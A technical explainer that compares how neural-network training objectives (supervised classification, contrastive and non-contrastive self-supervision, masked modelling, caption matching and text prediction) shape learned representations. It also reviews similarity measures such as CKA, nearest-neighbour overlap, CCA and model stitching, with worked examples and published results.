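# How the training objective shapes what neural networks represent: classification, self-supervision, language supervision and text prediction compared

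## What each training objective asks of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower a single number, the loss. The *objective* is this loss together with the task that defines it, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The network processes its input in layers, and its *representation* of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations it computes there. Training produces these representations in the course of lowering the loss, without anyone specifying them in advance.

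How much a network's representations depend on its training objective is an open question. By 2021 several methods that use no human labels had come within a few percentage points of label-trained networks at recognising objects in photographs. Networks trained with and without labels may have learned much the same representations, or different ones that support the same answers. To find out which, one has to know what each objective rewards. The names can mislead, since some objectives with unrelated names are very similar.

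### Encoders, heads and probes

Researchers usually keep only the *encoder* of a trained network, the part that turns an input into a representation. During training, another module takes the encoder's output. This module may be a classifier, a decoder that rebuilds the input, or a *projection head*, a small network whose output goes into the loss and which researchers discard after training.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a method called SimCLR and measured the effect of discarding the head. Their results show that what a network represents can change a good deal within two layers. They used a *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The layer before the head scored more than 10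 percentage points higher than the layer after it. They conjecture that the head removes information the loss penalises, which lets the encoder keep it. In a version trained with added rotations, a small classifier correctly identified how far an image had been turned 67.6% of the time using the layer before the head, but only 25.6% using the layer after it, where guessing gives 25%.

Two encoder architectures recur in vision. The first, the convolutional network, slides small filters over the image, so each early activation depends only on a neighbourhood of pixels. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that stacking more of these layers eventually made training worse. A plain 34-layer network had a higher error on ImageNet than an 18-layer one. They solved this with the residual network, or ResNet, which adds each block's input $x$ back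 to its output, $y = F(x) + x$, so that a block only has to learn a correction. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, applies four stages of these blocks at decreasing resolution, then averages over all positions to produce 2,048 numbers per image.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer, or ViT, which adapts an architecture from language processing. The network cuts the image into square patches, maps each to a vector called a patch token, and adds information about position. It also adds a class (CLS) token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. In the supervised version, the classifier takes this token's final state as input. Every layer uses self-attention to combine information from all the tokens through weighted averages, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. The common ViT-B/16 has 12 such layers, about 86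 million weights and 16-pixel patches, so a 224-pixel image gives 196 patch tokens. For a ViT, "the representation of an image" may therefore mean the class token or an average of the patch tokens, which can behave differently.

### Naming the class

Classification is the oldest of these objectives. For an image with representation $h$ and correct class $y$, and a weight vector $w_c$ for each class, the cross-entropy loss is

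$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h)}{\sum_c \exp(w_c \cdot h)}.$$

Classification training rewards a network for assigning a high probability to the correct class. Features that distinguish one spaniel from another do not lower the loss unless they also help separate spaniels from other classes.

### Matching two views of one image

Contrastive learning replaces the label with a pairing. SimCLR takes a batch of $N$ photographs and makes two copies of each by *augmentation*, a random change such as cropping or colour shift. Two copies of the same photograph form a *positive pair*; the other $2(N-1)$ copies in the batch are the negatives. If $z$ is the output of the projection head and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the loss for a positive pair $(i,j)$ is

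$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

This loss, generally known as InfoNCE, is lower when the outputs make it easier to pick out a photograph's other copy from all the rest. It is again cross-entropy, with the other copy as the correct class. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the loss.

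A batch of two photographs gives one positive and two negatives. If the positive has cosine 0.9, both negatives have cosine 0.1, and $\tau = 0.5$, the positive contributes $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$ and each negative $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. The fraction is $6.05/8.49 \approx 0.71$ and the loss is about 0.34. If one negative instead has cosine 0.8, as a photograph easily confused with the first might, the loss roughly doubles to 0.70. A network that gave every image the same output would have all three cosines at 1 and a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10, so InfoNCE penalises a constant output. With the original cosines and $\tau = 0.1$, the loss falls below 0.001, because at low temperature only negatives almost as close as the positive add much to the loss.

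Contrastive learning works best with many negatives, which takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues used batches of up to 8,192 photographs. Non-contrastive methods drop the negatives, so they need another way to prevent collapse, where the network gives every input the same output and all positive pairs therefore agree perfectly.

BYOL, from Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, uses two copies of the network. The online copy has an additional small module, the predictor $q$, and learns to predict from one view the output $z'$ that the target copy gives for the other:

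$$L = 2 - 2\,\mathrm{sim}(q(z), z').$$

BYOL trains an online network to predict, from one view of an image, the representation that a target copy of the network produces for another view. The target copy receives no gradient, and its weights are a slow moving average of the online weights. The idea grew out of an experiment in which a network trained to predict the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network reached 18.8% in a linear probe on ImageNet, while the random network itself reached 1.4%. A constant output would bring BYOL's loss to zero, but Grill and colleagues never observed training end there. They suspect that the joint updates to both copies are not gradient descent on any single loss. If so, the loss formula alone does not determine what BYOL learns, and the update rule has to count as part of the objective.

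Barlow Twins puts the obstacle into the loss itself. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, compute over a batch the correlation $C_{ij}$ between dimension $i$ of the outputs for the first views and dimension $j$ of those for the second, and minimise

$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum rewards dimensions that agree across views, and the second rewards dimensions that do not repeat one another. A ResNet-50 trained with both sums reached 71.4% accuracy in the linear probe after a shortened training run. It reached 57.3% with only the first sum and 0.1% with only the second, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

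VICReg, by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, separates the requirements further. For batches of outputs $Z$ and $Z'$ from the two views,

$$L = \lambda\, s(Z,Z') + \mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')].$$

Here $s$ is the mean squared distance between paired outputs, $v$ is a penalty on any dimension whose standard deviation over the batch falls below 1, and $c$ sums the squared covariances between different dimensions. The loss is low when the outputs for paired views agree, every dimension varies across the batch, and different dimensions are uncorrelated. Because $v$ and $c$ apply to each branch separately, the two branches can have different weights, architectures and even types of input. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) restates the same three terms.

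DINO returns to something like classification, with categories that nobody has defined. In Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a student network and a teacher network each turn a view into a probability distribution over $K$ outputs, and the student minimises

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t^{(k)}(x) \log P_s^{(k)}(x'),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are different crops. The teacher receives only large crops and the student small ones too, so the loss rewards a guess about the whole scene from a fragment. As in BYOL, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. Two operations on the teacher's output prevent collapse: centring subtracts a running mean, which stops one output from dominating, and sharpening uses a low temperature, which stops the distribution from going flat. Either alone leads to the collapse that the other prevents.

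### Restoring what is missing

*Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) contrasts the encoder-projector design of contrastive learning with the older encoder-decoder design, in which the target is the input itself. Masked image modelling belongs to the older line. The masked autoencoder, or MAE, from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), removes a random 75% of the patches, passes the rest through the encoder, and has a light decoder rebuild the pixels. With $M$ the set of removed patches, the loss is

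$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p \in M} \lVert \hat{x}_p - x_p \rVert^2.$$

Training a network to fill in missing parts of an image rewards a representation that retains enough information about layout, colour and texture to do so. Unlike every loss above, this objective does not reward discarding detail.

Two relatives of MAE change the target or the position of the decoder. SimMIM also predicts pixels, but it feeds placeholders for the hidden patches into the encoder and uses only a very light prediction head. BEiT uses cross-entropy to train the network to choose entries from a fixed visual vocabulary that another network learned beforehand, so it rewards predicting the right kind of patch more than the exact pixels. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Teaching Matters* that MAE's decoder is a separate network that is discarded after pretraining, whereas BEiT's forms inside the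 same transformer as its encoder, and that this strongly affects BEiT's later layers. The last layers of the two encoders therefore do not obviously correspond.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, hides part of the input as MAE does and predicts a representation as BYOL does. In the image version, a context encoder processes the visible region, and a predictor uses its output to estimate vectors $\hat{s}_j$ for the hidden regions. The loss is the distance between these estimates and the vectors $s_j$ that a slowly updated target encoder gives for the same regions, $\sum_j \lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \rVert^2$. Training therefore favors representations that capture whatever is predictable about the hidden regions, and the network does not need to predict detail that the target encoder leaves out.

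Image denoising, the objective behind diffusion image generators, corrupts the whole picture. Training mixes an image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ at a random level $t$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon,\, t) \rVert^2.$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of image and noise. To lower the loss, a single network has to model fine texture when there is little noise and the overall appearance of scenes when there is a lot.

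### Matching images with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images. For $N$ images with outputs $u_i$ and captions with outputs $v_i$, the loss is InfoNCE in both directions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_j)/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_j,v_i)/\tau}}\right].$$

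It rewards keeping what a caption would mention and what sets one caption apart from the others in the batch. The sigmoid variant, SigLIP, asks a yes-or-no question about each image and caption separately:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log \sigma\big(y_{ij}(a\, u_i\cdot v_j + b)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors, $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and $a$ and $b$ are learned. The objective rewards the network for classifying each pair correctly, and captions do not compete for a share of probability.

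### Predicting text

Text models split words into tokens and apply cross-entropy to the choice of token; the objectives differ in which tokens the network predicts and from what. A causal language model, such as those of the GPT line, minimises

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which rewards anything in the preceding text that helps to predict what follows. The representation of a token cannot depend on later tokens. A masked language model such as BERT hides a set $M$ of tokens and minimises $-\sum_{i \in M}\log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$, which rewards the use of context on both sides. BERT typically hides 15% of tokens, against MAE's 75% of patches; *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) explains the difference by how easily a network can fill small gaps in an image from low-level cues nearby.

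Span corruption, the objective of Google's T5, combines masked prediction with left-to-right prediction. It replaces stretches of text with markers. An encoder reads the damaged text $\tilde{x}$ in both directions, and a decoder writes the missing stretches $y$ from left to right, with loss $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}, \tilde{x})$. This rewards an encoding of the surrounding text from which the decoder can produce several missing words in order.

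Masked diffusion, the basis of diffusion language models, makes the hidden share itself random. It draws $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability $t$, and minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})\right].$$

This objective trains a network to restore a text with any fraction $t$ of its tokens masked, up to generating the whole text when all are masked. BERT's loss is close to the special case in which $t$ is fixed at 0.15.

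### What a comparison has to hold fixed

It is easy to measure how similar two published encoders' representations are, but harder to attribute the result to their training objectives. Chen and colleagues describe SimCLR as differing from standard supervised training on ImageNet only in its augmentations, projection head and loss, but any of these three could affect the representations.

Zbontar and colleagues report 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet for a supervised ResNet-50, while Caron and colleagues report 79.3%. The architecture, target and test are the same, so the 2.8-point gap presumably comes from other details of training. It is larger than the 2.1-point gap between Barlow Twins (73.2%) and DINO (75.3%) with the same architecture.

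Effects found in one architecture also don't necessarily carry over to another. In the linear-probe results that Caron and colleagues collected, DINO beats BYOL by 0.9 points on ResNet-50 and by 5.6 points on a small ViT with about as many weights. The effect of architecture depends in turn on the amount of data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs scored a few points below comparable ResNets when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

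Studies designed to compare objectives control for some of the other differences between networks. Walmer and colleagues compared six training methods in ViT-B/16, but their supervised model had first trained on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21k, and CLIP had trained on its own set of captioned images. A difference between CLIP and DINO in that study could therefore come from the captions or from the photographs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, mainly compare one contrastive method, MoCo v3, with one masked method, SimMIM, using the same architecture and training images for both. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, trained their own networks, three per method, all ResNet-50 on the small-image collection CIFAR-10. But SimCLR trained for 1,300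 passes over the data and the supervised networks for 300, and the batch sizes and augmentations also differed.

A controlled comparison would hold the following fixed:

- the training data, both the selection and the amount;
- the architecture, its size and, for a ViT, the patch size;
- the augmentations;
- the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, weight decay, batch size and length of training;
- the layer and token at which one reads the representation, and the inputs on which one compares.

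A comparison of objectives also needs several random initialisations per objective, because networks trained on the same objective differ from run to run. That variation is the baseline for judging differences between objectives.

Some of these factors cannot be held fixed when the objective changes. CLIP's captions are part of both its data and its objective. SimCLR's augmentations define its positive pairs, and using the same augmentations for every method can favour one over another. When Chen and colleagues replaced weak colour distortion with their full default policy, SimCLR's probe accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.5%, while a supervised network's fell from 77.0% to 75.4%. A single recipe can therefore put some methods at a disadvantage, but tuning each method separately makes the recipes differ. A more informative design also varies the recipe within one objective and uses a similarity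 score, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), to check whether this changes the representations as much as changing the objective does.

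## What it means for two representations to be the same

Two networks almost never give an image the same vector, even when they share an architecture, a dataset and an objective. Reordering the units of a layer, along with the weights attached to them, changes the vectors but not the network's output. A comparison therefore has to specify which differences to ignore. Researchers have treated two representations as the same when they have the same geometry, when they give each input the same neighbours, when a linear map turns one into the other, or when one can replace the other inside a working network.

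These standards can give different results even on a very small example. Four images show a cat and a dog, each sitting and lying down. Network A stores only the class, network B stores both class and pose, and a variant of B triples the scale of the pose.

| Image | A | B | B, pose tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting cat | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Lying cat | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Sitting dog | −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
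| Lying dog | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

A linear probe for cat against dog is perfect on all three.

### The same geometry

One way around the problem of reordered units is to compare relations between inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two representations, with one row per input and one column per dimension, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

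$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number comes from writing out, for each network, a table of inner products between every pair of inputs and taking the cosine between the two tables.

In A's table, two images of the same class have inner product 1 and two images of different classes have −1. In B's table, an image has inner product 2 with itself, 0 with an image that shares only its class or only its pose, and −2 with an image that shares neither. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding the products gives 16. A's table has norm 4 and B's has norm $\sqrt{32}$, so CKA is $16/(4\sqrt{32}) \approx 0.71$.

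Tripling the pose coordinate leaves the numerator at 16 but raises the second norm to $\sqrt{1312}$, so CKA falls to 0.11. The two cats now have inner product −8, while the sitting cat and the sitting dog have 8. Pose now affects the inner products more than class does, although the class is as easy to read out as before.

Rotating or reflecting a representation, reordering its units or rescaling all of it by one factor does not change CKA, but stretching a single direction does. Kornblith and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that networks trained from different initialisations develop similar high-variance directions, and that distances between inputs, which depend mostly on those directions, are useful in practice. The drawback is that a low-variance direction hardly affects the score, even if the classifier depends on it.

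Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an older method from neuroscience, used to compare brain areas, individuals and species. For each system, it tabulates the dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs, then correlates the two tables. The result depends on how one measures dissimilarity and correlation. With Euclidean distance and ordinary (Pearson) correlation, RSA gives 0.50 for A and B, and −0.44 once the pose is tripled. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a whitened form of RSA under certain conditions.

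### The same neighbours

Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each of $n$ inputs, one lists the $k$ inputs closest to it in each representation and counts how many appear in both lists. If this count is $m_i$ for input $i$, the score is the average share of neighbours in common,

$$\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{nk}.$$

With $k=1$, each cat's nearest neighbour in A is the other cat. In B, the other cat and the dog in the same pose are equally close. If the pose had scale 0.9, the other cat would be nearer and the overlap with A would be 1, while at scale 1.1 the dog would be nearer and the overlap would be 0. Over the same range, CKA falls only from 0.78 to 0.64.

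The score doesn't depend on exact distances or on anything beyond the $k$-th neighbour. Two networks that form the same tight clusters can therefore get a perfect score even if one places cats next to dogs and the other places them next to lorries. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a hybrid called CKNNA, which computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. When all pairs are included, CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA.

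### Equal up to a linear map

A linear probe can undo any invertible linear transformation of its input. B and its tripled version are therefore the same representation if we only care about what a probe can read, even though the CKA between them is only 0.78. Dividing one coordinate of the tripled version by three recovers B. A and B are different by this standard. Dropping the pose turns B into A, but no map can recover B from A, because both cats have the same number in A.

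Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures this kind of agreement. It finds linear combinations of the dimensions in each representation that correlate as strongly as possible, and researchers usually report the average correlation over the dimensions of the smaller representation. For A and B this average is 1 at either scale of pose, so it doesn't show that B contains something A lacks.

A more serious limitation, which Kornblith and colleagues prove, is that any score unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as inputs. On 1,000 images, a linear map can fit one such 2,048-dimensional representation to any other, including random noise. Such scores therefore need many more inputs than dimensions.

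There is also a theoretical reason to expect linear agreement. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that assign probabilities to answers $y$ through an inner product:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the representation of the input, with $M$ dimensions, and $g(y)$ is a vector for the answer. Standard classifiers, GPT-style and BERT-style language models and some contrastive models have this form. Suppose that a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, assigns exactly the same probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities of any two answers $a$ and $b$ is then equal in both models. Taking logarithms removes the denominators and leaves

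$$(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x)=(g'(a)-g'(b))\cdot f'(x).$$

The differences for $M$ such pairs of answers form the columns of two matrices, $L$ and $L'$, which satisfy $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, $f(x)=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x)$ for every input. The output probabilities therefore determine the representation up to an invertible linear map, a property Roeder and colleagues call linear identifiability.

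Invertibility requires at least $M+1$ possible answers, where $M$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions in its smallest version. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet does not, because it has 2,048 dimensions and only 1,000 classes. Its class probabilities leave more than half of those dimensions unconstrained.

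The theorem covers only the layer just before the output. In 2020, Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were more linearly related than any of the three earlier layers they tested. The theorem also assumes that both models give probabilities for the same question. A classifier gives probabilities over classes, while SimCLR gives probabilities over the other images in a batch, so the theorem does not imply that they learn the same representation.

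Even when networks are trained on the same objective, their probabilities only come close to being equal, and nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less about their representations than equal ones do. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this by construction. In their first model, every class vector $g(y)$ has length $\rho$, and each input's representation points closest to the vector of its most probable class. They build a second model by shuffling the vectors among the classes and moving the representations of each class's inputs along with its vector. As $\rho$ grows, both models give almost all the probability to the same class for each input, so their outputs become nearly identical. But the clusters of representations are still arranged differently in the two models, and no linear map aligns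 them.

In a numerical version, raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. This is compatible with the exact theorem because the proof relies on ratios of probabilities. Lowering the probability that a model gives "lorry" for a picture of a cat from one in a million to one in a billion has almost no effect on the KL divergence, but it changes where the representation of the cat picture lies relative to those of lorries.

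Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a ResNet-18 twice on CIFAR-10 with a representation of only two dimensions. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. The two networks' outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. A two-dimensional representation forces the classes into a ring, which wider networks do not need.

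They also define another distance between output distributions, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary, which does limit how dissimilar the representations can be. The limit is loose. If the distance is $\epsilon$ and the representations have $M$ dimensions, the dissimilarity is at most $2M\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1, so with 2,048 dimensions $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.00024 to rule anything out. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks had more similar representations, and their outputs were closer by this distance.

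### Interchangeable parts

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter takes the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, freezes both, and trains a simple layer between them. If $r$ is the representation from below, $T_{>\ell}$ the part of the top network $T$ above layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of permitted connecting layers, the stitching penalty is

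$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}(T_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)-\mathcal{L}(T),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task. A penalty near zero means that $r$ serves the upper layers about as well as their own lower layers did.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) argue in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that stitching is a better test than CKA because it is unaffected by whatever the task does not need. Adding 1,000 dimensions of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, but the connecting layer can discard the noise. The stitching penalty is also measured in task error, and it can differ depending on which network's representation is fed into the other.

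Their main comparison of objectives used ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. They stitched the lower layers of self-supervised networks, including SimCLR and DINO, to the upper layers of a supervised one through a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every image position. The penalty was low at every layer. In a smaller experiment, they compared a SimCLR network with a supervised network, both ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and also computed CKA. Stitching worked in both directions, with a penalty of at most 3 percentage points, in the same range as the penalty between two supervised networks trained from different initialisations. CKA between the SimCLR and supervised networks ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, and was lower than CKA between the two supervised networks. Stitching therefore suggests that changing the objective made no more difference than changing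 the random seed, while CKA suggests that it made more.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the representations differ only superficially, in directions that do not matter for classification. The four images show why that conclusion depends on the task. A and B are interchangeable if the upper layers only have to name the animal. If they also have to name the pose, B can still replace A, but A cannot replace B because it lacks the pose information. The CIFAR-10 result shows that SimCLR and supervised training both capture the information needed to name ten classes, in a form that a simple map can pass on. It does not show whether the two representations share any other information.

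Later work has challenged stitching more generally. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) had already distinguished two ways to train the connecting layer: to reproduce the activations that the upper layers normally receive, or to minimise the error of the whole stitched network, as Bansal and colleagues did. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitching a late layer of one small ResNet to a much earlier layer of another could give high accuracy. They suspect that the connecting layer gives the upper layers an input that differs from their usual one but happens to produce the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that training on task error can even make another layer appear more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself, and that directly matching activations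 avoids this problem.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites an experiment in which networks trained to rely on different visual cues for the same task were still compatible, and agrees that calling them similar on that basis is misleading. Stitching measures compatibility, which two quite different representations can have. Bansal and colleagues did rule out the simplest form of this worry, that the connecting layer could make any two networks compatible by itself. When they stitched an untrained network below a trained one, the penalty was high at later layers.

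### Chance baselines and a benchmark

A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated representations would score. For mutual nearest neighbours, two unrelated representations of $n$ inputs share on average a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours. With $k=10$, an overlap of 0.1 is therefore about ten times chance for 1,000 inputs, but exactly chance for 101. Comparisons of predictions also need a baseline, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will be right or wrong together on 82% of inputs even if their errors are independent.

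The baseline for linear CKA can be high. Two sets of independent Gaussian noise with $p$ dimensions each, measured on $n$ inputs, have a CKA of roughly $p/(n+p)$. With 2,048 dimensions, this is 0.67 for 1,000 inputs and 0.17 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the baseline, but not to zero. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists an unbiased variant among the refinements of CKA. Researchers can also estimate the baseline directly by repeatedly shuffling which input belongs to which row in one of the representations and recomputing the score. Claims that more capable models converge on a shared representation depend on this kind of calibration.

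Shuffling does not account for similarity that comes from the architecture. Bansal and colleagues found that the early layers of a trained ResNet-18 resembled those of an untrained one, as measured by both stitching and CKA. If two objectives produce similar early layers, a comparison with an untrained network is needed to tell whether training contributed to the similarity.

Even with a baseline, a measure may not track the differences one cares about. In *ReSi*, a benchmark covering 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 measures on networks where they had reason to expect particular differences. Two of the six tests check whether pairs of networks with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained with different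 amounts of label noise, different artificial cues that give away the label, or different amounts of augmentation. The last checks whether similarity falls as the distance between layers of one network grows.

The table gives results for CKA and for Jaccard similarity, a neighbour measure that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours across the two lists. The vision network is a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and the language network is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Higher is better, and 1 is perfect.

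| Test | CKA, vision | Jaccard, vision | CKA, language | Jaccard, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.36 | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| Prediction difference | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Label noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Artificial cues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Layer distance | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

No measure performs best in every domain or on every test. Across all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranks first for vision overall, although CKA does better on several tests with this ResNet-18. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the domain and the difference being studied. Their results are only an indirect guide to choosing a measure for a change of training objective, because they trained every network in the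 benchmark to classify and compared only the last hidden layer in every test except the one on layer distance.

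## Where vision networks agree and where they part, layer by layer

Vision networks trained with different objectives tend to have similar representations in their early and middle layers and different ones near the output. Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from comparing contrastive training with closely related methods or with classification. Networks trained to restore missing parts of an image fit the pattern less well. They differ from the others from the early layers on, and their last layers can again resemble their own first layers.

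### SimCLR and supervision in a ResNet

The clearest evidence that different training objectives can produce similar middle layers comes from a 2021 experiment by Grigg and colleagues, who compared SimCLR with supervised training in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The network has 16 blocks in four groups. For each block, they recorded the correction $F(x)$ to the block's input $x$ and the sum $x + F(x)$ for 10,000 test images, then computed CKA between the layers of the two kinds of network.

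The sums were very similar at corresponding depths until the last group of blocks, although at the start of each group SimCLR's layers briefly resembled slightly earlier supervised layers. The corrections were similar only in the first few blocks, where both objectives may produce simple edge detectors. Grigg and colleagues conclude that the two objectives lead to similar representations by different steps. CKA's high baseline for wide representations can't explain why the sums were more similar than the corrections, because both have the same number of dimensions. But some of the similarity between sums may carry over from earlier layers. Each sum contains the previous one, so networks that are similar early will stay similar until the corrections become large enough to change the geometry.

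In the last group the sums diverge quickly, and two further scores help to explain why. The first is the CKA between a layer's representation and the class labels, with each label written as a vector containing a single 1. It equals 1 when the layer stores only the class and is lower when the layer also stores something else, such as the pose in the cat and dog example. For the second score, Grigg and colleagues computed the CKA between a layer's representations of two randomly augmented copies of the test set. A high value means that augmentation hardly changes the geometry of the representation.

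Similarity to the class labels rose with depth throughout both encoders, but much faster in the last group of layers of the supervised network. Similarity between augmented copies rose with depth in SimCLR, most steeply in the last few layers. In the supervised network it started high, fell until the last group and then recovered slightly. So learning to ignore augmentations also sorted the images by class, but the reverse did not hold. A plausible reason is that cropping and colour changes leave little in a small photograph intact except the object, whereas a classifier can keep information about crop and colour as long as it does not change the answer.

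Each network received the augmentations it had trained with, which were weaker for the supervised network, so the heights of the two curves are not comparable. But the supervised network's score fell even under these weaker augmentations, which supports the one-way result.

In both networks, linear probes predicted the classes more accurately with depth, even in the last group, where the geometries of the two networks' representations diverged.

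### Attention across the image

A ViT can combine distant patches from its first layer on, so its training objective has more influence than a ResNet's over the order in which it processes local and global information. In 2022, Walmer and colleagues measured this by attention distance, the attention-weighted average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. They compared six ViT-B/16 models: a supervised classifier, CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT.

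All six models had many long-range attention heads in the first layers and shorter attention distances around layers 3 to 6. The distances then increased again in the supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3, until the last layers had only long-range heads. MAE and BEiT kept a mixture of short and long ranges, as might be expected of models trained to fill in a patch from its surroundings. Larger and smaller models trained with the same method showed similar patterns.

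All six networks also had heads that attend to the neighbouring patch in one fixed direction, which lets a transformer detect when one feature is directly above or beside another. In each network, the overlap between the best head's attention and the main object stopped improving around layers 3 to 6.

Attention distance doesn't measure whether different patches collect different information. Park and colleagues measured this in 2023 for MoCo v3 and SimMIM. Let $q$ be a patch position chosen at random and $k$ a position chosen according to that patch's attention weights. Their score is the normalised mutual information

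$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)H(k)}},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. It is 0 if every patch attends to the same places and 1 if each patch attends to a single patch of its own.

In the later layers, MoCo v3 scored far lower than SimMIM. MoCo v3's attention maps traced the outline of the object, but they were almost the same for every query patch. Self-attention therefore adds nearly the same vector to each patch, which moves whole images apart in the representation space without separating the patches within an image. In SimMIM, self-attention changes each patch differently.

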